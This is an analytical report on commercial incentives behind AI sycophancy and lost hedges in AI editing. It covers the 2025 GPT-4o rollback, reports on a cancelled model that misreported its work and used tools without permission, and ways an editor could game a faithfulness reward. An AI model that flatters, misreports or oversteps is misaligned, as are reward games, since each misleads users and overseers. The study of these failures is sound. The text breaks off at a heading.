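Suppose a user believes that a loft conversion would add £40,000 to the value of a house, and the assistant's best estimate is £50,000. The user will judge the assistant's expertise partly from its answer. A source with precise evidence relies on it, so its answers are often further from what people already think than those of a source with poor evidence. An answer far from the user's own estimate therefore looks expert, and a company that only wants to look expert should exaggerate the difference by having its assistant give a figure above £50,000.

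Let β be the weight that a source gives to its own evidence, between 0 and 1. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, β is 0.97 for an assistant as good as advertised (β_H) and 0.3 for the actual assistant on this topic (β_L). If the user never checks, the company's best policy multiplies the distance between the user's belief and the assistant's estimate by

√(β_H / β_L) = √(0.97 / 0.3) ≈ 1.8,

which turns £50,000 into about £58,000. If the user checks a quarter of answers, chosen regardless of content, the multiplier falls to 1.19 and the answer to £51,900. Even if the user checks every answer, it is still 1.06, or £50,600.

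People may instead check the answers that surprise them. A check tends to hurt the weaker assistant even when it has answered honestly, because its estimates are further from the truth than the advertised assistant's would be. The company then benefits from giving answers close to what the user already believes, since users check those less often. Cheng and Reshidi keep the same two values of β and let the chance of a check rise from zero towards a quarter as answers become more surprising. The company's best policy is now to shift about 85% of estimates towards what the user already believed and exaggerate only the most surprising ones.

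On this account, sycophancy decreases on topics where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised. It also decreases where the assistant knows almost nothing, because the company then has to make the assistant's answers vary more widely so that it looks informed. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing sycophancy across topics.

If the model is right, removing the reward for agreement from training would not remove this motive, and checking every answer equally would replace flattery with exaggeration.

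The weak point of Cheng and Reshidi's model is the pattern of checking, which they assumed rather than observed. That pattern is plausible when, for example, an employee is blamed only for mistakes that depart from normal practice. The model also assumes that the company fixes its policy in advance and that users know the policy.

The answer in the model is a single number that doesn't show how sure the assistant is, so any parallel with lost hedges is loose. Writers presumably check an unrecognizable paragraph more closely than a familiar one, and a paragraph still looks familiar after a "may" is deleted.

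### How many users have to notice

An invented calculation shows how much depends on noticing. Suppose that faithful edits cost a developer 1% of its subscribers, who find them clumsy, and that unfaithful edits cost it a quarter of the subscribers who notice them. If a share n notices, faithfulness pays when

n × 25% > 1%,

that is, when more than 4% of subscribers notice. In general, the threshold is the share of customers lost to clumsy edits divided by the share of noticers who leave.

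Customers could differ widely in how much they value faithfulness relative to polished prose. Lawyers may tolerate clumsy prose but drop a tool that alters a claim, while someone polishing a birthday message may do the opposite.

| | Original example | Law firms | Casual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lost through faithful edits | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Noticers who leave | 25% | 80% | 5% |
| Share who must notice for faithfulness to pay | 4% | 0.6% | 40% |

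Suppose that 30% of law firms notice distorted edits, but only 3% of casual users do. If its assistant distorts edits, the developer loses 24% of its law firms but only 0.15% of its casual users. If it must offer everyone the same assistant, faithfulness is more profitable only when law firms provide more than about 7% of its revenue. Below that share, the developer earns more by giving everyone, including the law firms, an assistant that distorts edits.

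A developer that can offer two versions would sell the faithful one to the lawyers. That would solve the lawyers' problem, but it wouldn't help people who read what casual users write. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking that the assistant preserves users' meaning. Including that cost would raise every threshold.

### Reputation and repeat custom

By the same arithmetic, competition can reward faithfulness, because people use an assistant many times. If each subscriber has a 0.5% chance of noticing a distortion in any month, about 5.8% will have noticed after a year, which is above the 4% threshold if the other figures cover the same year. Word of mouth lowers the threshold, to 2% if everyone who leaves persuades one other subscriber to go.

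Even if the researcher never rereads the text, a colleague or a reviewer may ask why she claims that the drug works for older patients generally, and she may trace the sentence back to the assistant. But people who write mainly for strangers might have almost no chance of noticing such errors, and a year of use would then change little.

Professional buyers have further advantages. A law firm can try several assistants on its own documents before signing a contract, have someone compare each edit with its source, and spread the cost over hundreds of lawyers. It can also demand compensation for errors. This is closer than reputation to the liability that worked in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment. Casual users benefit only if the developer sells them the same assistant.

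Users who want an honest assistant may think they have to give up something else to get it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some people who had tried ChatGPT's customisation options to reduce sycophancy felt that the options made the model less intelligent. If that belief is common, a developer could lose customers by offering honesty as a setting, even if the setting did not make the model less intelligent.

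### Users who expect flattery

Flattery does less harm if people allow for it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared participants who leaned in opposite directions on the same decision. The ordinary chatbot favoured whichever way each person leaned, yet the gap between the two groups' final choices was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided alone. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push the two groups apart.

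Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect some sycophancy and correct for it, so they still get the useful information in the answer. In the model, extra sycophancy does harm because users don't expect it. In line with this, the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of less frequent users. But the experiment did not show people making the correction, so the explanation remains an inference.

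Users can protect themselves from flattery by discounting an assistant's praise, but this doesn't necessarily reward honesty. If users subtract two points from every assistant's ratings, an assistant that stops inflating its ratings will seem two points too harsh until users learn that it has changed. Developers may therefore keep their assistants flattering because users expect it, even though nobody is fooled.

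Discounting is also much less effective when an assistant drops hedges. If an assistant always adds two points to its verdict, a reader can subtract them. But if it turns both "may shorten" and "shortens" into "shortens", the reader cannot tell which one the author wrote. Trusting every statement a little less would make the reader doubt the confident claims too much and the tentative ones too little.

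### Competition among AI providers

Some theorists have shown that users can do well even when no developer shares their aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults assistants built by rival drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drugs. Since one company's sale is another's loss, the commercial biases cancel out when the companies' aims are averaged, which leaves the doctor's aim.

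The proof relies on this cancelling. At equilibrium, no company can gain by switching to a fully helpful assistant. Taking the average over all the companies, their combined aim would not gain from such a switch either. But the combined aim is the doctor's own, so the doctor must already be doing about as well as with a fully helpful assistant. One version of the result is

user's benefit ≥ benefit from a fully helpful assistant − 2ε − δ,

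where ε is how far the combined aim can miss the user's, and δ is how much the outcome depends on which company makes the switch.

Competition can correct developers' biases only if those biases pull in different directions. If every developer gains from agreeable answers, no combination of their aims removes the bias. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that all 102 models favoured the user's leaning is discouraging, although it describes what the models do, not what their developers want. Models vary more in how they change the certainty of claims, since a few weaken claims more often than they strengthen them. Even so, opposite errors help an author reach a faithful sentence only if the author compares them.

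For competition to reward faithfulness, users also have to know how faithful each assistant is. In the version closest to an ordinary subscription, they work out how much each assistant would benefit them during an evaluation period and then choose the best. They cannot do this if faithfulness is a credence good, meaning one whose quality users can't judge even after using it. Trying the alternatives may not be enough for sycophancy either. More than half the participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic assistant after trying all three, and Naveed and Fain warn that favourable ratings may not show how helpful or reliable an assistant is.

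#### Different users, different products

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. If developers can tailor an assistant to each user, and their aims meet a similar condition, every user does nearly as well as with a fully helpful assistant. But if each developer must offer everyone the same assistant, the market can settle on assistants that tell users almost nothing useful. The law firms and casual users in the invented example face a milder form of this problem.

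In a simpler model, whether a minority gets its own product depends on its size and the number of developers. Suppose three equally well-known developers each offer one style of editing, and authors choose the style they want. If all three offer bold edits, each gets a third of the market. A developer that switches to careful edits gets every author who wants them, so switching increases its share if those authors are more than a third of the total. With 17 developers, 6% would be enough.

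*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies competing systems that classify data and shows that better technology can leave users worse off. In one example with three developers, better data lowers the error rate of the best single system from 40% to 30%. But the developers' systems give the same answer more often, and the share of users for whom no developer gives the right answer rises from zero to 10%.

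People who edit inside another company's software may never choose a model, because the platform chooses for them. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) includes these platforms in its analysis of the market. In one of its examples, a new model that works well for everyone leads both platforms to drop models that suited particular groups better, and average user welfare falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.84. More choice can therefore do harm, though the example doesn't show that it usually does.

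### What decides between the two sides

Most of the quantities that would settle the argument are unknown, and the gaps are larger for lost hedges.

| Condition | Lost hedges | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| How many users notice | No direct measurement | Some do, but no reliable rate for ordinary use |
| How many noticers leave | Not measured | Some say they have left, but no rate |
| How many customers a developer loses by avoiding the fault | Not measured | Experiments on preferences, but no published cancellation figures |
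| Whether surprising output gets more checks | Not measured | Assumed by Cheng and Reshidi |
| Whether developers' biases offset each other | Models err in both directions | All 102 models lean towards the user |

A developer could test whether faithfulness pays without measuring each quantity separately. It could give randomly chosen subscribers an editor that keeps their hedges, give the rest the usual editor, and compare cancellations after a year. Fewer cancellations in the first group would mean that faithfulness already pays, and more would mean that it doesn't, at least for those customers. The test wouldn't measure the harm to people who read what the subscribers write.

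## What have developers done when approval and honesty pulled apart?

In the best-documented case, OpenAI released a model because the users who tested it liked it, then withdrew it within days because many others found it absurdly flattering. Since then, it has made ChatGPT less agreeable, restored some of its warmth when customers complained, and cancelled another model partly for dishonesty. Nearly all of this concerns sycophancy. There are some relevant rules about dropping hedges, but very few published results.

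### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, as it did every few months. The fullest account of that update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

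An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 below an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 above it on the thumbs signal. If the developer weights the two signals at 80% and 20%, the flattering reply scores 0.14 lower overall. At 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 higher. With even starting odds and β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, this change in weights raises the share of flattering replies after training from 20% to 55%. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

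The company then put the new version through its usual checks. The new version scored well on prepared test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the existing one. It concluded that these users liked the new version, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used the product. Some of the company's expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, so it had to weigh those impressions against the favourable numbers. It went with the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

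The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from that week, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### What reporters found

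Neither account discusses money. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) come closer to doing so in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, some of them anonymously. Readers can check several of their claims against what the company has published.

Four employees told the reporters that the April version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's own account is less specific but lists "usage patterns" among the things it compares. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that the company had been tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use since early 2023, which was controversial among researchers at the time. The claim about return visits is therefore plausible,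 though OpenAI has not released the data.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the reporters are right, though, the warning OpenAI had was more than a vague impression.

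The reporters also give a simpler cause than OpenAI does, writing that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI describes a combination of changes and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's explanation is probably better on this point, since the company names particular changes and admits it isn't sure how much each contributed.

### Evidence for both sides

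The release supports the commercial argument. OpenAI found that people approved of a sycophantic model and released it despite its own experts' doubts. The A/B test used two kinds of signal that are more closely tied to income than paid raters' choices are.

The motive is harder to determine. A team that believed user approval was the best measure of quality would have made the same decision as a team seeking more subscriptions. OpenAI's explanation, that it trusted the users who had tried the model, is consistent with either motive.

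The withdrawal counts against the premise that the market doesn't correct the fault. Users complained at once, and OpenAI gave up a version that had won its A/B test. Users could react so quickly because the flattery was easy to recognise and ridicule. For example, when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. It is much harder to notice or mock an assistant's omission of a hedge such as "may", so the episode gives little reason to expect similar complaints about that.

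The correction was also incomplete. After users complained, OpenAI removed the most conspicuous flattery by going back to a version from late March called GG. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so hundreds of millions of people still had a default model that the company considered too agreeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

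Some harms from sycophancy took much longer to appear than an A/B test lasts. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and reporters had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Such lawsuits give a company a commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, but only after the harm has happened.

### Less warmth, then more

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. According to the introduction to *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, an interview with Turley that month, OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back, and Turley had not expected the backlash.

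OpenAI then tried to vary how ChatGPT responded in different conversations. In September, Turley said that ChatGPT might switch to a more careful model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). In October, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax its restrictions. Customers can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

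A choice of tone doesn't have to affect honesty, but these changes were partly a response to commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" that October, telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the announcement, which is fairly strong but second-hand evidence.

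OpenAI could have pursued its 5% target for daily users without more flattery, for example through search alone. In August, Turley had roughly estimated that a third of ChatGPT's retention gains came from improving the model itself, including its personality, a third from new capabilities such as web search, and the rest from ordinary product work such as letting people use it without logging in. But the memo does show that the company connected a less validating model with weaker use and considered that a problem.

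#### The results developers publish

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release. When it launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them.

Anthropic has published results that show the conflict between approval and honesty more directly. In December 2025, it reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, a model from that August. In a harder test, the new models took over real conversations that older models had handled badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, and the larger Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic said it had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. So it knowingly accepted a worse result on one test of sycophancy in exchange for a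 model that people found more pleasant.

Those models are now a year old, and each company designed its own tests, so the figures can't be compared between companies. They also fit poorly with Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models, which included 2026 releases and found no significant trend in either direction. The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things. A developer can train a model to stop the extreme flattery that the developer's own test prompts provoke, while the model's ordinary first replies still slightly favour the user.

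### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned debut, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in The Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

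In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, not to stop launches. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It appears to have kept that promise sixteen months later, when it blocked a release for deception.

The cost is harder to judge because OpenAI has not said how much revenue it expected to lose. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation may have meant a month or two without an upgrade.

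Customers would also hate these faults. A business that discovers an assistant has used its systems without permission, or has lied about finishing a job, has good reason to cancel its contract, so refusing to release such a model is partly self-interest. A model that flattered customers and that they loved would be a harder test of the company's priorities, and that was the situation in April 2025.

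Both faults have counterparts in editing. An assistant that deletes a "may" and then reports "I only corrected the grammar" has misdescribed its work and done more than the author asked. The examples in the reporting on OpenAI's tests all concern actions and tools, and there is no sign that the tests covered anything like this.

### Subscriptions and advertising

In *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, Turley argued that OpenAI has no reason to make ChatGPT flattering, because its customers pay by subscription. Rachitsky notes on the episode's official page, *Inside ChatGPT*, that they recorded it the day before GPT-5 launched. Turley said that the company did not care how long people spent in ChatGPT, that "our incentive is just to solve your problem", and that people who like the product will subscribe. Later, he quoted the saying "Show me the incentive and I'll show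 you the outcome" and concluded that the sycophantic update was a bug. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which Turley had worked on and which came out on the Monday of the same week, makes the same case.

The claim about time is credible, because a subscriber pays the same however long they stay, and every extra message uses more of OpenAI's computing power. But a company can have no interest in how long users stay and still depend on their approval. In the same answer, Turley said that retention "is actually the thing we look at". According to the written version, OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this is a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A flattering assistant can bring more people back the next day without making conversations longer. HH apparently did so, and ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so the subscription model did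 not prevent the one clear case in which OpenAI put approval first.

#### When the adverts arrived

Five months after the podcast, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in the United States. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), the free tier and Go, a new $8-a-month plan, would carry adverts, but Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise would not. The accompanying principles, quoted in Reece (2026), were that adverts would not influence answers, conversations would stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, defended the plan as a way to pay for wider access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

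ChatGPT's ad business had an annualised revenue rate of $1 billion at the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate is extrapolated from a short period, so a figure taken just after a shopping holiday probably overstates a full year's revenue.

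Many observers expect advertising to weaken the principles. Reece thinks a company that earns money from adverts will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the promise about time spent is the hardest of the three to keep.

A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI still has little temptation to make people stay longer. Advertising income of $3 billion a year, spread over more than a billion weekly users, is at most $3 each. If that income rose in proportion to time spent, making people stay 10% longer would earn about 30 cents per user. OpenAI would earn as much by persuading one more user in 800 to take a Plus subscription at $240 a year. If advertising income were ten times higher, it would have to persuade one in 80, and keeping the promise would mean giving up much more income. For now, the main commercial reason to please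 people is still to make them return and subscribe, as it was before the adverts.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the promise that adverts do not affect answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't see the training data or fine-tuning, so they can't tell whether a developer has slightly tilted a reply towards a product. In March, OpenAI (2026) reported that its pilot had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about how people feel, but it doesn't show that the answers were unaffected, because people wouldn't lose trust over a tilt they couldn't detect.

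#### Rivals without adverts

Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and made OpenAI's adverts the theme of its first Super Bowl campaign (杨, 2026, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*). Altman called the campaign "dishonest" and accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people, according to AIChief. He added that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the whole United States use Claude.

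The quarrel shows that companies can compete on a quality that customers can see. Anyone can check whether Claude carries adverts, so Anthropic can advertise their absence. It couldn't run the same campaign about hedges, because viewers couldn't easily check the claim. Going without adverts also doesn't remove the incentive to please users, since Anthropic's subscribers can cancel too. Anthropic mentioned how pushback felt to users in its explanation for Opus 4.5.

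Advertising has little to do with why AI assistants drop hedges. An advertiser gains nothing when ChatGPT strengthens a claim in someone's report, and the plans professionals are most likely to use for serious editing carry no adverts. Whether developers preserve those customers' hedges depends on subscriptions and business contracts.

### What the rules say

In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI discourages sycophancy and asks models to express uncertainty where it matters. It compares good feedback to a firm sounding board rather than a sponge that gives out praise. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released HH, but the rule had no effect because no pre-launch test measured whether the model followed it.

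Anthropic published a similar document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Under it, Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise their engagement, and should convey exactly as much confidence as it has.

Rules of this kind cover the model's confidence in its own claims, not the doubt that an author has expressed in a draft.

One example in Anthropic's document comes close to faithful editing. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want radical changes, so a model that alters the substance has interpreted the request too liberally. An assistant that followed this advice would keep the author's hedges.

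Practice lags behind the rule. Claude Opus 4.7, released after the document, changed the certainty of more than half the sentences that Belem and colleagues asked it to rewrite for a newspaper. A newspaper rewrite calls for more change than an edit for flow, so this does not prove that the model broke the rule. The rule is probably too general to settle such cases, because it doesn't mention hedges and a model could easily treat the loss of one short word as a matter of style.

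### Who tests edits?

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy before it had a test for it, and the company changed its behaviour once it had both. Faithful editing is roughly where sycophancy was in early 2025. OpenAI says its pre-release checks cover maths, coding, conversation, personality, general usefulness and several kinds of danger. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to add checks for sycophancy, hallucination, deception and reliability. As described, none of these checks compares an edited text with its source.

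The closest thing to such a test from a large developer may be FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind. It gives a model a long document and a request, such as to summarize or rewrite it, and other models judge whether the document supports everything in the reply. A summary that changed "may shorten" to "shortens" should fail if the judging models detected the change. But the benchmark combines all kinds of unsupported statements into a single score, so a developer couldn't use it to learn how many hedges its model drops. A rewrite that made every claim more tentative might well pass.

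Developers may lack a test for hedges because they haven't thought of measuring them, not because they have decided hedges aren't worth the money. Similarly, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy three years after Anthropic had built one. Descriptions of writing ability suggest that developers focus on how well a model writes. Turley told the podcast that GPT-5 was "an incredible editor" with better taste than older models, and the Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra counted writing among its improvements. A model with excellent taste might be more likely to cut a "may" that sounds clumsy.

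## How can faithfulness be measured and rewarded in training?

A developer could train an assistant to edit faithfully by checking each rewrite for changes in meaning and lowering its reward for those the author didn't request. No published experiment appears to have trained an editor in exactly this way. The closest work has trained models to keep a text's general meaning, to report claims they disagree with, or to express their own uncertainty accurately.

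### What a meaning check compares

A meaning check lists what the source commits its author to and compares each commitment with the rewrite. Five kinds are easy to lose.

| Commitment | Source | Unfaithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The drug may shorten stays | The drug shortens stays |
| Frequency | Patients often improve | Patients always improve |
| Scope | Some older patients | Older patients |
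| Cause | Patients who took the drug left sooner | The drug got patients home sooner |
| Precision | Roughly 1.5 percent water | Exactly 1.5 percent water |

For each commitment, the checker looks for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. In an example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026), a mineral containing 1.49% water fits the source's "roughly 1.5 percent" but not the rewrite's "exactly 1.5 percent", so the rewrite claims more than the source. The checker doesn't need to know how much water the mineral really contains. It can also catch weakened claims by looking for a situation that the rewrite allows and the source rules out.

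Ordinary similarity scores miss these changes. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for doctors and rewrite them for patients. BERTScore, a standard measure of how similar two texts are, was about 82% throughout. Yet when the models mentioned a finding from the source, they kept its level of certainty less than half the time unless the prompt asked them to, and at best 63% of the time when it did. These figures also cover plain denials such as "no evidence of", which made up about a third of the phrases in the test.

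Du and colleagues also asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the certainty of individual phrases, and it was right 78% of the time. A model that drops hedges when it rewrites can therefore often recognise them when asked, so one model could plausibly be used to check another.

The wording of a check affects which errors it catches. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty for judging summaries, such as whether the summary omits a "may" or turns a hypothesis into an established fact. Four of the six cover only overstatement, so a summary that added "perhaps" to every sentence would pass those four. *RIGOURATE* (2026) trains a model to score, from 0 to 1, how far a scientific claim overstates its evidence. That could help a reviewer, but it doesn't measure whether a rewrite keeps the author's meaning, since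 a rewrite that deletes a cautious author's "may" could still get a good score if the evidence is strong.

### How reliable are the checks?

Models used as checkers are easily distracted. Kaliutau took 80 short passages and changed one commitment in each. Forty of the changes concerned possibility, 29 frequency or quantity, and 11 precision. Four models then judged whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of the source, under three conditions:

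- the rest of the passage stayed as it was;
- another model had reworded the rest but kept the altered sentence word for word;
- the judges saw the same reworded passage, along with a short checklist covering qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause.

The judges should have rejected every passage. The table shows how many they approved, out of those for which they gave a usable verdict.

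| Judge | Rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

On the same passages, rewording raised the rate of false approvals by between 23.3 percentage points (GLM) and 60.0 points (DeepSeek), depending on the model. The checklist then cut the rate by between 24.0 points (GLM) and 76.0 points (DeepSeek). No verdict changed in the opposite direction in either comparison.

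DeepSeek's explanations suggest one reason. One alteration replaced "often" with "always" in a source's claim that we often mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected the change when the rest of the passage was untouched, but when the rest was reworded, it approved the passage and described a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". It had detected the change but treated it as minor, and a checklist can correct that by setting a stricter standard. Gemma may instead have missed many of the changes, since none of its explanations for its 61 false approvals mentioned both the old word and the new one. That would fit with the 19 errors that remained after the checklist.

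One of the experiment's weaknesses is that the reworded passages may contain changes of meaning besides the planted one. A review of 24 passages found a possible extra change in 20. The extra changes gave the judges more reason to reject, so they can't explain why approvals rose. But they may explain part of the checklist's success, because a judge could have rejected a passage for an extra change instead of the planted one.

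A more serious gap is that Kaliutau did not test the judges on good paraphrases. The only passages they should have accepted were copies of the source with a heading added, and GLM still rejected 8 of these 77 when it used the checklist. A judge with a checklist might reject a large share of faithful rewrites, which would make its verdicts a poor training signal.

Only three of the eight comparisons met the study's own standards for complete data and correct answers on the control passages, though the missing verdicts could not have reversed the direction of any result. The study used one rewriting model, and one annotator chose the changes. Because the changes were planted, the results don't show how often real distortions get past a check.

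### Turning a check into a reward

The simplest way to use a meaning check in training is to subtract a penalty for each changed commitment:

reward = F − p × N

Here F is a score for how well the rewrite reads, N is the number of commitments it changes without the author asking, and p is the penalty for each such change.

We can use the earlier sentence about hospital stays to work out how large p must be. Reply A keeps all three hedges and reply B drops them. If 60% of raters prefer B, its fluency score is 0.41 higher than A's, as in the earlier example. A halfway version drops only "may": "Our results suggest that the drug gets some older patients home sooner." The other scores below are invented.

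| Version | Fluency | Changes | Reward if p = 0.2 | Reward if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unchanged | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reply A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Halfway version | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Reply B | 0.91 | 3 | 0.31 | −1.49 |

With a penalty of 0.2 per changed commitment, reply B no longer scores highest, but the halfway version does. The penalty has to exceed the largest gain in fluency per changed commitment. That gain is 0.14 for reply B (0.41 divided by 3) and 0.30 for the halfway version. A small penalty would therefore teach the assistant to drop single hedges wherever deleting one most improves the sentence.

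A penalty just above 0.30 makes reply A the best answer but barely discourages the halfway version. With even starting odds and β at 0.1, as before, reply A becomes 99 times as likely as the halfway version when its reward is higher by 0.1 × ln(99), or about 0.46. That requires a penalty of about 0.30 + 0.46 = 0.76.

That assumes a perfect check. If the check catches only a quarter of dropped hedges, the penalty must be four times as large, or about 3, to have the same average effect. On the reworded passages without the checklist, Gemma and DeepSeek caught slightly less than a quarter.

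Increasing the penalty works only if the check misses unfaithful changes at random. If it always misses the same kind of change, no penalty is large enough, because training will steer the assistant towards that kind. Kaliutau's results suggest that the assistant might learn to reword everything around the altered claim.

### Ways to cheat

An assistant can avoid every penalty by returning the source unchanged. In the table, copying scores 0.30 less than reply A, so it isn't the best policy if the check is accurate. But with a penalty of 3, copying scores higher than reply A once the check wrongly flags more than 10% of faithful rewrites. With a penalty of 0.76, that threshold is 39%. A weak check needs a large penalty, so each false alarm takes more off the score of a faithful rewrite.

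If a check counts only missing hedges, an assistant can also cheat by adding "may" and "perhaps" throughout without losing points. Counting added hedges as changes too prevents this. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), for example, classifies changing "confirmed" to "claims" as unfaithful.

An assistant can also delete a difficult claim along with its hedge. Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, describe this problem in systems trained to make text more readable. Deleting words and clauses raises a readability score, so the system learns to delete too much. A check on edited text should therefore count missing claims. A summary has to leave things out, so a check on a summary can only test whether the remaining claims are faithful and include the important ones.

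*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes another way to game a reward, in a system that earns points when the evidence it cites supports its medical claims. Because the system could cite many pieces of evidence for every claim, making it likely that at least one supported it, the researchers limited how much it could retrieve. An editor might similarly state a finding boldly in one sentence and cautiously in the next. A check that only looked for the source's "may" somewhere in the rewrite would miss the bold sentence. The check therefore has to compare the rewrite's claims with the source, as well as the source's claims with the rewrite.

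#### Changes the author wants

Sometimes the author wants a claim to change. For example, a researcher with new data might write, "Make the claim about older patients definite." The reward should leave that change out of N and penalise an assistant that ignores the request. A vague request such as "make it punchier" is harder. It is safest to read it as covering only style, but a developer could also train the assistant to offer the bolder version separately and say what has changed.

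The check should count commitments rather than words. Shortening "might possibly" to "might" removes a hedge but leaves the claim about as uncertain. A reward that counted words would penalise this ordinary edit and push the assistant back towards copying.

### What training has achieved

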